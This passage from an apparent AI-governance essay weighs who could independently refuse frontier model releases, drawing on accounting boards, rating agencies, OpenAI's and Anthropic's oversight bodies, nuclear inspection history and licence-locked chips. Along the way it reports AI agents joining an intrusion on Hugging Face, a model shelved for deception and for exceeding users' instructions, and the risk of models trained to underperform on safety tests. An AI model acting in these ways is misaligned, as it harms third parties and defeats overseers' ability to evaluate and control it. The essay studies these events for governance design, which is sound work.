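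Financial history offers one encouraging case of private regulation and one terrible one. Gadinis favours the encouraging one, international accounting standards. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write common rules for company accounts, and for 25 years it was in effect a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

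The separation from the profession worked well, but it happened because a government agency had something the club wanted. An AI standards body might need similar pressure, such as a rule that federal agencies buy only models that meet an independent board's standards.

The board's independence from governments has been less secure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European leaders wanted banks to be able to avoid reporting some of their losses. The board changed the rule within days and skipped its usual public consultation. The American accounting board, which has a similar design, loosened its rules in April 2009, three weeks after members of Congress berated its chairman at a hearing. Both boards had resisted for months, but they gave way when the stakes were highest, and no government had to dismiss anyone.

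Bond issuers chose and paid the credit rating agencies that rated them, an arrangement that the accounting board gave up but the agencies kept. Regulators made the ratings powerful by writing them into the rules on what banks and pension funds could hold. Before 2008, a few investment banks brought the agencies a great deal of business in mortgage securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could go to another. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

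The agencies' reputations were supposed to prevent this, and Ball counts on reputation to discipline AI developers as well. But a firm that has built a reputation over decades can profit quickly by exploiting it, even if doing so ruins the reputation. Honest error also contributed, because the agencies believed their own models, which assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to bonds, much as the experiment in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law replaced the board with a study, and issuers still choose their agencies. It is very hard to take this choice away from an industry that has had it for decades. Congress would find it much easier to assign verifiers from the start, while the verification business barely exists.

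A decision on one model is more like a credit rating than an accounting standard. An accounting standard applies to every company, and the people who write it seldom know which one will lose most. But a credit rating concerns one product, and the client waiting for the rating wants that product sold. The accounting case therefore supports letting an independent private board write the safety standard. It gives much less reason to let a private body decide whether a particular developer has met the standard, especially if the developer pays.

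The Council on Foreign Relations article sets a similar limit on funding. It calls the rating agencies the closest analogy to AI companies that fund their own evaluators. It argues that no money from AI companies should influence the definition of a safe model, though the companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

### If the members and the supervisor both want a release

A supervised private body could not stop such a release for long. Suppose its examiners conclude that a new model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but the president wants the armed forces and American companies to have the model before China catches up. The other developers have similar models nearly ready and would prefer a lenient precedent.

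Under Thomas's design, if the examiners failed the model, the developer could appeal to the board. On a board like FINRA's, the ten industry governors would need the votes of only two of the 12 independent governors to overturn the finding. The industry would have approved all 12, except any remaining from the first board. They might still refuse to overturn the finding, because the industry could not dismiss them and their terms would be long.

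The developer would then appeal to the supervising agency, whose head the president could replace, and the agency could clear the model. The developer would have no reason to challenge that decision in court. Other people might struggle to establish a right to sue over a harm that had not yet happened. Congress could let the private body sue, but the model might be in use long before a judge ruled.

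Congress could slow this kind of override by keeping the model off the market during the appeal, at least if the Supreme Court accepts the Sixth Circuit's view. It could also make the override more embarrassing by requiring the agency to publish its reasons alongside the examiners' findings. These measures would deter some presidents, but probably not one who believed that the country's security depended on the model.

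The body would do better if its members were the only ones who wanted the release. An indifferent supervisor could let the refusal stand, and the law would count that as sufficient supervision. Independent governors and the charge on computing would help most in such cases.

Competing verifiers would do worse than a single body, because a developer refused by one could hire another or, in a voluntary scheme, proceed without one. Compulsory insurance might do slightly better. An insurer needs nobody's permission to turn down a customer, and a president cannot order it to risk its money. But the government could offer the coverage itself, as Congress did for reactor owners in 1957.

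## Oversight bodies that AI companies set up for themselves

A developer can also set up its own overseer and agree in advance to obey it. No president can dismiss the overseer's members, but its power comes from the developer's consent. The main danger is that the developer, or the people who make the company valuable, will withdraw that consent when a refusal becomes expensive.

The table describes three bodies that oversee AI developers, along with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

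| Body | Legal form | What it may block | Who appoints and removes members | Who can amend its charter | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | Board of a charity that controlled the company | Anything the company did | The board itself | The board itself | Dismissed Altman, who returned within days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the nonprofit's board | The release of a model or system | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, after notifying California | Two formal requests for delay |
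| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Delaware trust that holds special shares | Nothing directly; it elects company directors | The trustees choose their successors | Shareholders can change it without the trustees if a large enough majority agrees | None made public |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Company owned by an irrevocable trust | Meta's decisions on individual posts | The trust appoints members and can remove them only for misconduct | The trust, Meta and the board jointly | Has overturned Meta in most of its rulings |

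### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a profit-making company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no vote on the charity's board, whose directors chose their own successors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

The four directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, an expert on nonprofit law testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. The directors' dispute with Altman was partly about a model. Tasha McCauley, one of the four, testified that he had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, according to an account carried by Sarkari Forms.

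Three days after the dismissal, Microsoft offered Altman a job and said it would hire OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

The directors still controlled the charity, the company's name and its models, but most of the value depended on Microsoft and the employees. Microsoft owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and had a licence to use the technology. The employees knew how to build the next model. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, or roughly $110 million per employee, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if large numbers of employees left.

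An employee who quit alone would have given up a great deal without changing anything. Microsoft's offer made it much safer to leave as a group. Once most of the staff had signed, anyone who stayed could expect to work for a company with almost no staff. Campbell, a former employee, testified that, as she understood it at the time, Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. An employee could sign for that reason without deciding who was right.

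### When people can leave

A veto holds only while the developer's staff and investors would lose more by leaving than by obeying it. In the earlier example, a 90-day delay costs the developer $2 billion. A refusal would give them a reason to leave if they could rebuild the business at another company for $1 billion, but they would wait out the delay if rebuilding cost $10 billion.

Employees can sway a board just by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did when they got what they wanted with a letter. Directors who expect such a letter may approve a model they would otherwise have refused, so a long period without a revolt is weak evidence that the staff would accept an expensive refusal.

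Leaving a company is unusually easy in the AI industry. Researchers can change employers in a week, and California does not enforce most contracts that would stop them from joining a competitor. A power company, by contrast, cannot move a nuclear reactor to a more lenient owner. A refusal that binds every AI developer is much harder to escape because the new employer has to obey it too, but no company can create such a rule by itself.

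The 2023 case is an imperfect test of a veto over models because the directors removed a popular leader and gave the staff almost no explanation. Employees might have accepted a three-month delay if they had seen alarming test results. Leaving has probably also become harder since then. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, and a departing team could not take its customers or data centres along.

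### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee only made recommendations to the board (Carrier Management, 2024), and its members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

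OpenAI meanwhile wanted to end the charity's control. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces this effort to Altman's dismissal and return. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, objected to the first plan but accepted a revised one in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a public purpose written into its charter.

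The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions placed on OpenAI's restructuring. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to OpenAI's charity and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a company director. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

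When the deal was announced, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the charity's control "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided a little such evidence. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He also said nobody had pushed back. This may mean managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Nobody has published which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

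The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 is less encouraging. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and other reports. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The coalition could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

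The committee can stop only what it knows about, its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The committee's powers over testing are also unclear. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) promises it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI's actions on safety and security, which might cover a risky test as well as a release, but that right is in a contract that the company has not published.

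In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the charity's board and the committee. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that management did not want a docile committee.

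He also advises CAISI, which tests models for the government. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. OpenAI's committee has therefore gained an expert who can no longer help CAISI with its main task.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, points out that only two of the charity's 11 directors, Christiano and Kolter, do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine could outvote them to change the committee's members. Those nine have a legal duty to put the mission first on safety questions, but they also oversee a company that is preparing to sell shares to the public.

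### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot reject a model themselves, but they can choose directors who might reject one or replace a chief executive who insisted on releasing it. They picked Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic also consults them about changes to its safety policy. No refusal by the trust has become public, and because its powers are so indirect, outsiders cannot tell whether it has considerable influence or almost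 none.

Anthropic allows a sufficiently large majority of its shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, and the required majority grows as the trust gains seats. The company explained that the arrangement was an experiment and might need correcting. But if a refusal threatened most of the company's value, shareholders of every kind would have the same reason to vote together, so the trust would be weakest in the case where people most want it.

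Even without such a vote, directors elected by the trust could face what OpenAI's board faced in 2023. If they dismissed Amodei over a model, his colleagues might follow him to another company. Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, could decide whether to support him or the board.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has given its board better formal protection than either AI developer has given its overseers. In 2019 it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, and it later added more. The trust cannot remove members because of how they decide cases. Meta has promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It has generally kept this promise, even though the board has overturned Meta's decisions in most of the cases it has decided.

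Meta loses little by obeying the board's rulings on individual posts, because restoring or deleting one post has almost no effect on its profits. The board's broader recommendations are advisory. In 2023 the board told Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025 the company ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without asking the board first.

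A company can therefore respect an overseer's independence for years if each decision has little effect on its business. An AI gatekeeper's refusals would be more like the policy changes that Meta reserved the right to decide itself. The funding arrangement for Meta's Oversight Board is still worth copying, since OpenAI's committee has no publicly known budget comparable to the board's.

### Models that companies held back

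Companies held back some models in 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also stopped training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, and that Astra was some weeks late. OpenAI released the model in early September.

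OpenAI then confirmed on 28 September that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This looks like a management decision. Jain works for the company that makes the models, and a company's safety team can recommend a delay without being independent of the company. Kolter's committee may have been involved, but it is not credited with the refusal in the public account.

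OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to shelve the model. An assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. The earlier version of Astra was already on sale, so the company gave up an improvement rather than its only new model. California was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jain's explanation may still be sincere, but a company without an independent overseer might have done the same.

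An independent check is most valuable when going ahead would benefit the company but harm society, which in the earlier example was true for risks between 0.4 and 20 percent. Nobody has published a risk estimate for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the fact that it was shelved doesn't show that OpenAI would stop a model in that range.

Better evidence would be a case in which management recommended a release, the committee refused, and the refusal held. OpenAI could publish the committee's decisions next to management's recommendations, removing details that would help attackers. If the decisions always matched the recommendations, outsiders would have reason to doubt that the committee added much.

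Managers can also reverse their own restraint. In August, just before OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it need not slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each company may have judged its own models correctly, but each was deciding for itself, with a competitor ready to take its customers.

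### Making consent hard to withdraw

The best reply to these doubts is that a company can consent in a way it cannot easily take back. When founders set up a charity, they dedicate its assets to a purpose, and a public official can go to court to protect that purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone, because its mission is to benefit all of humanity.

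OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have left the charity with only a minority shareholder's powers, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The charity kept its control because two attorneys general had the power to challenge the plan. Private enforcement has been much less effective. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued over its shift toward profit, but in 2026 a jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed the claims.

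California's agreement with OpenAI ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The charity must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement does not explicitly require it to get permission. The charity controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board may give them up. An attorney general could sue to stop either step as a breach of the charity's duties, but would have to persuade a judge.

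The attorneys general can protect the committee's right to refuse, but they cannot force it to use that right. A judge could probably block a plan to abolish the committee, but would find it much harder to rule that directors had broken their duty by approving a model after reading a long safety report. A judge also could not have ended the 2023 employee revolt, because charity law protects a charity's property and American courts do not order employees to keep working.

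Lawsuits are also slow. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the intrusion became public. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The suit came after the harm, though it may make developers more careful about testing.

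Companies may also promise less once someone can enforce their promises. California's SB 53 made published safety frameworks enforceable. To comply, OpenAI issued a new framework in May 2026, separate from its older, broader one. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. The new framework also says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older one commits the company to working with outside testers.

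When an attorney general is the enforcer, part of the gatekeeper's power again comes from a state. This is still better than a federal agency in one respect, because voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware and the president cannot dismiss them. Anthropic has no similar agreement. Its trust lets the company and certain groups of shareholders enforce the trust's terms, although the trustees might need to resist those same parties.

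State officials also have their own interests. OpenAI's first promise in California's agreement is to keep its headquarters in the state, where, according to the agreement, the company generates thousands of jobs. Asianet Newsable, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says Altman personally assured Bonta that OpenAI would stay, and that such assurances helped win approval. The company can still ask its charity to approve a move, as long as the charity gives the attorney general 21 days' notice.

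## Dividing the decision among several bodies or countries

A gatekeeper that gets its power from one president, company or attorney general can lose it when that party changes its mind. The gatekeeper might be safer if its power came from several parties and none could withdraw it alone. The general argument against independent gatekeepers does not clearly cover this case.

### A seat for a third party

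The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued for dividing regulatory power in *Tripartism* (1991). They reasoned that inspectors and companies that deal with each other repeatedly learn to cooperate, which often works better than punishing every breach, but can also trade favours more easily. A 1986 study of 96 Australian regulators, which Braithwaite co-wrote, found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, covered a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired from the industry. An AI gatekeeper would probably have all four features.

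Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an example from the political scientist John Scholz about a factory that emits sulphur. If the factory makes an honest effort and the agency overlooks technical breaches, the factory removes 100 tons of pollution at a cost of $2 million. If the factory cheats while the agency stays lenient, it removes 50 tons for $1 million. If the agency enforces every rule and the factory does the minimum, it removes 75 tons for $3 million, which is worse for both sides than honest cooperation. A company that wins over the agency can cheat and still be treated leniently.

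Their remedy is to let a public interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the company, and sue under the same law as the regulator. The group could then go to court if the regulator let the factory cheat. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction on workplace safety, letting elected union representatives accompany inspectors and challenge a failure to act.

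*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out a model in which any one group can start enforcement, so a company has to win over the regulator and every group separately. Suppose winning over each of them costs a developer $600 million, and avoiding a delay is worth $2 billion. The developer would profit if it had to win over only the regulator. With three groups added, it would have to spend $2.4 billion, so it would do better to accept the delay. A group's leaders can be won over too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to compete for the seat and members to be able to vote their leaders out.

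The model assumes the company pays separately for each body it persuades, but some arguments can persuade all of them at once. If a developer convinces the public that China is about to overtake the United States, swaying four bodies costs no more than swaying one. A critical reply, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

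A group might also be too eager to refuse, since a dramatic lawsuit can attract more donations than a quiet compromise. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to become more reasonable once they have real influence, as they think Sweden's trade union confederation did. The evidence is thin, and Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". Scholz found that across 34 American states, workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers complained more to the regulator, but poor enforcement may have caused the complaints.

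For frontier AI, the right to see everything would be the hardest to grant. Test results can reveal how to attack a power grid or make a pathogen, so only a few people with security clearance could see them. The group's members would then struggle to tell whether their representative had given in. The group would also need engineers who can cost $1 million a year. It could perhaps pay them with a share of a levy like the one Thomas proposes. Even so, a regulator could not quietly approve a model that had failed its tests if someone outside the government had seen the results and could go to court.

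### Why shared pressure matters more than the number of bodies

A law could give several bodies a vote on each model instead of a right to sue. The table illustrates this with three bodies and invented error rates. Each body wrongly passes 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones. Their mistakes are independent except where noted.

| | All three must approve | Two of three suffice |
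|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model passes | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| They refuse a safe model | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| A dangerous model passes when one body approves everything | 4% | 36% |
| They refuse a safe model when one body refuses everything | 100% | 19% |
| A dangerous model passes when one pressure has a 15% chance of capturing all three | 15.7% | 23.8% |

If all three must approve, the chance of passing a dangerous model is 0.2³, or 0.008, as with the inspector, judge and committee in the earlier example. But a safe model also needs all three approvals, so the chance of refusing it is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If two approvals are enough, the chance of passing a dangerous model is 0.104 and the chance of refusing a safe one is 0.028.

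In the earlier example, developers submit 30 models a year, one of them dangerous, and each 90-day delay costs $2 billion. The unanimous rule would wrongly delay about seven more safe models a year than the two-of-three rule, at a cost of about $14 billion. It would also raise the chance of stopping the dangerous model by 9.6 percentage points. That improvement is worth the cost only if releasing the dangerous model would cause more than about $147 billion in expected harm. A model that could cause a $500 billion catastrophe would need a 29 percent chance of doing so to reach that threshold.

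The unanimous rule works well if one body gives in to developers, because the other two can still refuse. But it also lets a hostile government block everything by controlling a single body.

The last row of the table assumes that one pressure has a 15 percent chance of capturing all three bodies, so that they pass whatever they receive. Under the unanimous rule, the chance of passing a dangerous model becomes

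0.15 + 0.85 × 0.008 ≈ 0.157

This is almost 20 times the original 0.008. Doubling the number of bodies to six would only reduce it to 0.150, and the six would refuse 47 percent of safe models when free of pressure. Keeping three bodies and halving the shared pressure would reduce it to 0.082. Once there are a few bodies, finding members with different loyalties helps much more than adding members.

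Three federal agencies would share a president who, since *Slaughter*, can dismiss nearly all agency heads. A federal agency, an elected state attorney general and an insurer with its own money at risk would share fewer sources of pressure. However, all three might still rely on the same test results from the developer, and Congress could override the state law that gave the attorney general a vote. The designers of such a system would have to identify what could influence all of its members at once.

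### The atomic authority that nobody built

Regulators in different countries answer to different governments, so they should face fewer of the same pressures. The most ambitious attempt to use this separation came in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, addressed the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. The authority would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could detect misuse only if it knew more than anyone else, a position no AI gatekeeper is close to holding.

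An earlier American report, on which Baruch drew, proposed spreading the authority's plants across several countries to address the fear that one country would take over the authority. If the arrangement collapsed, each side would keep some of the plants and none would have a decisive lead.

The plan led to disputes over voting and the order of its steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources first, while the United States could abandon the process and lose little. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring all atomic weapons to be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect.

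Baruch also wanted to stop countries that broke the agreement from using their Security Council vetoes to escape punishment. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto, and it had reason to fear majority votes. On 30 December the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The talks produced no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

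Better voting rules would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat it, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They find that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily consider an agreement possible or desirable.

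An AI authority that included the United States and China would have the same problem with voting. Either country could block the other's models under a unanimous rule, whether or not they were safe, and under a majority rule one of them might lose every important vote and leave. A further difficulty, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, is that there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, whereas more nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to strike back after an attack. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single historical case.

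### Inspectors who cannot stop a country

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was what remained of the idea. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on LessWrong, calls it "much weaker". The agency does not own or license dangerous plants. Its main job is to provide the safeguards for a 1968 treaty. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the treaty as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, with no timetable.

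If inspectors find that material is missing, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council. The council can then impose sanctions, as it did against Iran from 2006, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The agency itself cannot make a country stop. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

The agency can't even inspect without the country's cooperation. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of those sites since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The agency's head told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces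 military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

An AI agency built this way could run tests but would have no veto. It could still help countries that wanted to keep an agreement and needed proof that others were keeping it too. But a trained model is harder to track than uranium, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing from the owner's inventory.

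### The dismissal of José Bustani

An international official who answers to many countries can still lose the job because of one country. In 1997 José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites under a global treaty. In May 2000 its member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term ending in 2005.

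By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani removed. It accused him of mismanaging money and harming staff morale, and objected to his offer of inspectors to help UN agencies check Iraq's weapons. Bustani blamed the financial trouble on an inadequate budget. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) quotes him as saying he had made people in Washington uncomfortable because he was "too independent".

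The United States first tried to remove Bustani in March, when it asked the organisation's executive council for a vote of no confidence. The motion got 17 votes, with five against and 18 abstentions, and failed because it needed two-thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special conference of the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The conference needed only two-thirds of those who voted for or against. Bustani would have kept his job if abstentions had counted, because the motion would then have needed 66 votes from the 98 countries present.

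The United States paid 22 percent of the organisation's budget. An official there told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. This was a shared pressure, as the table uses the term, because every member would suffer if the organisation ran out of money. Some countries may also have agreed with the American complaints, so the vote doesn't prove that the threat decided the outcome.

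Bustani challenged his dismissal before the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which ruled for him in *Judgment No. 2232* (2003). The judges found the stated reasons "extremely vague" and noted that he had no fair procedure in which to defend himself. They held that member states could not have unlimited discretion to end an appointment early, because that would expose officials to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a hearing before an independent body. They set the decision aside and awarded him his lost salary, 50,000 euros in damages and 5,000 euros in costs.

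This was a strong argument for protecting an organisation's head from removal, but it came 15 months late. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and his replacement was already running the organisation. A country that wanted to remove the head of an AI authority could easily afford such a sum. The authority would need a rule keeping its head in office until an independent panel had heard the case.

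The IAEA's head at the time, Mohamed ElBaradei, fared better. He told the Security Council in March 2003 that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. The United States later opposed giving him a third term, found little support and relented in 2005. By then it was clear he had been right about Iraq, which probably helped him. Answering to many governments can protect an official if most of them are willing to disagree with the richest one.

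### An AI authority or mutual recognition

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can refuse a model.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, an Oxford paper, considers three stronger arrangements. The first would stop dangerous AI from spreading to more countries, and the second would verify limits on what everyone may develop or use. The third is an international monopoly, which the paper considers because it finds no clear example of major powers limiting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A monopoly would remove the race between countries. But if the same body developed and approved the models, it would have the conflict of interest that the US Atomic Energy Commission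 had, and there would be no rival to expose its mistakes.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less centralised arrangement, in which an international organisation would certify each country's system of AI regulation and leave individual models to national regulators. Countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from places without a certificate. The organisation's power to refuse would come from many countries' control over access to their markets, so no single government could withdraw all of it. A country with a very large economy might still decide it could manage without a certificate, or threaten countries that enforced the ban.

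Countries could also recognise each other's approvals, to save developers from repeating the same tests. If any one approval opened every market, the gatekeepers would be much weaker. With the error rates in the table, a developer that could try three countries would get a dangerous model approved 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). It would also apply to the most lenient country first. If the countries recognised each other's refusals instead, a model would need approval from all of them, as under the unanimous rule, and a country could refuse a model to hurt a rival.

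Aviation shows how much this trust depends on each regulator doing its job. The EU and the United States accept much of each other's work on aircraft, and Europe relied heavily on American certification of the 737 MAX. After the crashes, the EU's aviation agency carried out its own review and let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, two months after the Americans did.

Countries could share evidence but keep their decisions separate. American and European drug regulators already rely on each other's factory inspections while deciding for themselves which drugs to approve. Sharing AI test results would save time for testers, who are scarce. But a flaw in a shared test would mislead every country at once, so each should probably run at least a few tests of its own.

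### Chips that need a licence

All of these gatekeepers depend on someone obeying their refusals. Another approach would be to build hardware that won't run a large training job without permission. CyberScoop points out that governments have little hope of restricting data or algorithms, but that very few companies make the processors frontier models need.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe how this might work. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor, which all data going in or out would pass through. Guarantee processors on different chips could exchange authenticated messages to add up the computation in a training run. If the total exceeded a set amount, the processors would check for a valid licence and block the run if there was none. Trying to open the enclosure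 would erase the secret keys that let the chip prove its identity, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Software inside the guarantee processor would contain the rules. To keep owners from ignoring new rules, the chip could stop working unless it received an update every three months or so. A gatekeeper could then refuse by doing nothing, which is the default that favours it most.

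Several countries could share control by each holding a digital key. The chip might accept a licence only if at least three of five key-holders had signed it. A president who dismissed the American key-holder and appointed a loyal one would still have only one of the three signatures needed. With the error rates in the table, a three-of-five rule would pass a dangerous model 5.8 percent of the time and refuse a safe one 0.9 percent of the time. Both rates are lower than under a two-of-three rule, as long as the five key-holders make their mistakes independently.

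Petrie and colleagues were confident in April 2025 that some version was feasible, but they expected the physical security and verification methods to take perhaps several years. Chips could already encrypt data while processing it and prove certain facts about their own configuration, though Nvidia's version did not yet work across several AI chips at once. Early systems might have to rely on locks, seals and cameras. The full design would have to withstand a government that had physical possession of the chips and plenty of time. Every country would also have to be able to inspect it, since one hidden flaw could defeat all five key-holders at once.

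The chips could not check everything a gatekeeper cares about. A guarantee processor could measure the size of a training run, but it could not detect whether someone was looking for a software flaw to fix it or to exploit it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could also require safety tests during training, but they consider it very hard to stop a developer from training a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

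Older chips would have no such lock. If the world's computing power doubled every year, they would make up only one-eighth of it after three years. But that eighth would equal all the computing power that existed when the rule began, which would be plenty to train a model at that year's frontier.

The companies that make the chips are a deeper problem for independence. Nvidia designs its chips in California, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and a Dutch company supplies machines essential to making them. Each company must obey its own government. The US government could order Nvidia to sell chips without the lock, perhaps in an abrupt letter like the one Anthropic received in June. China already makes its own AI chips and could leave the lock out. Petrie and colleagues accept that any state able to produce chips could gradually leave the agreement this way.

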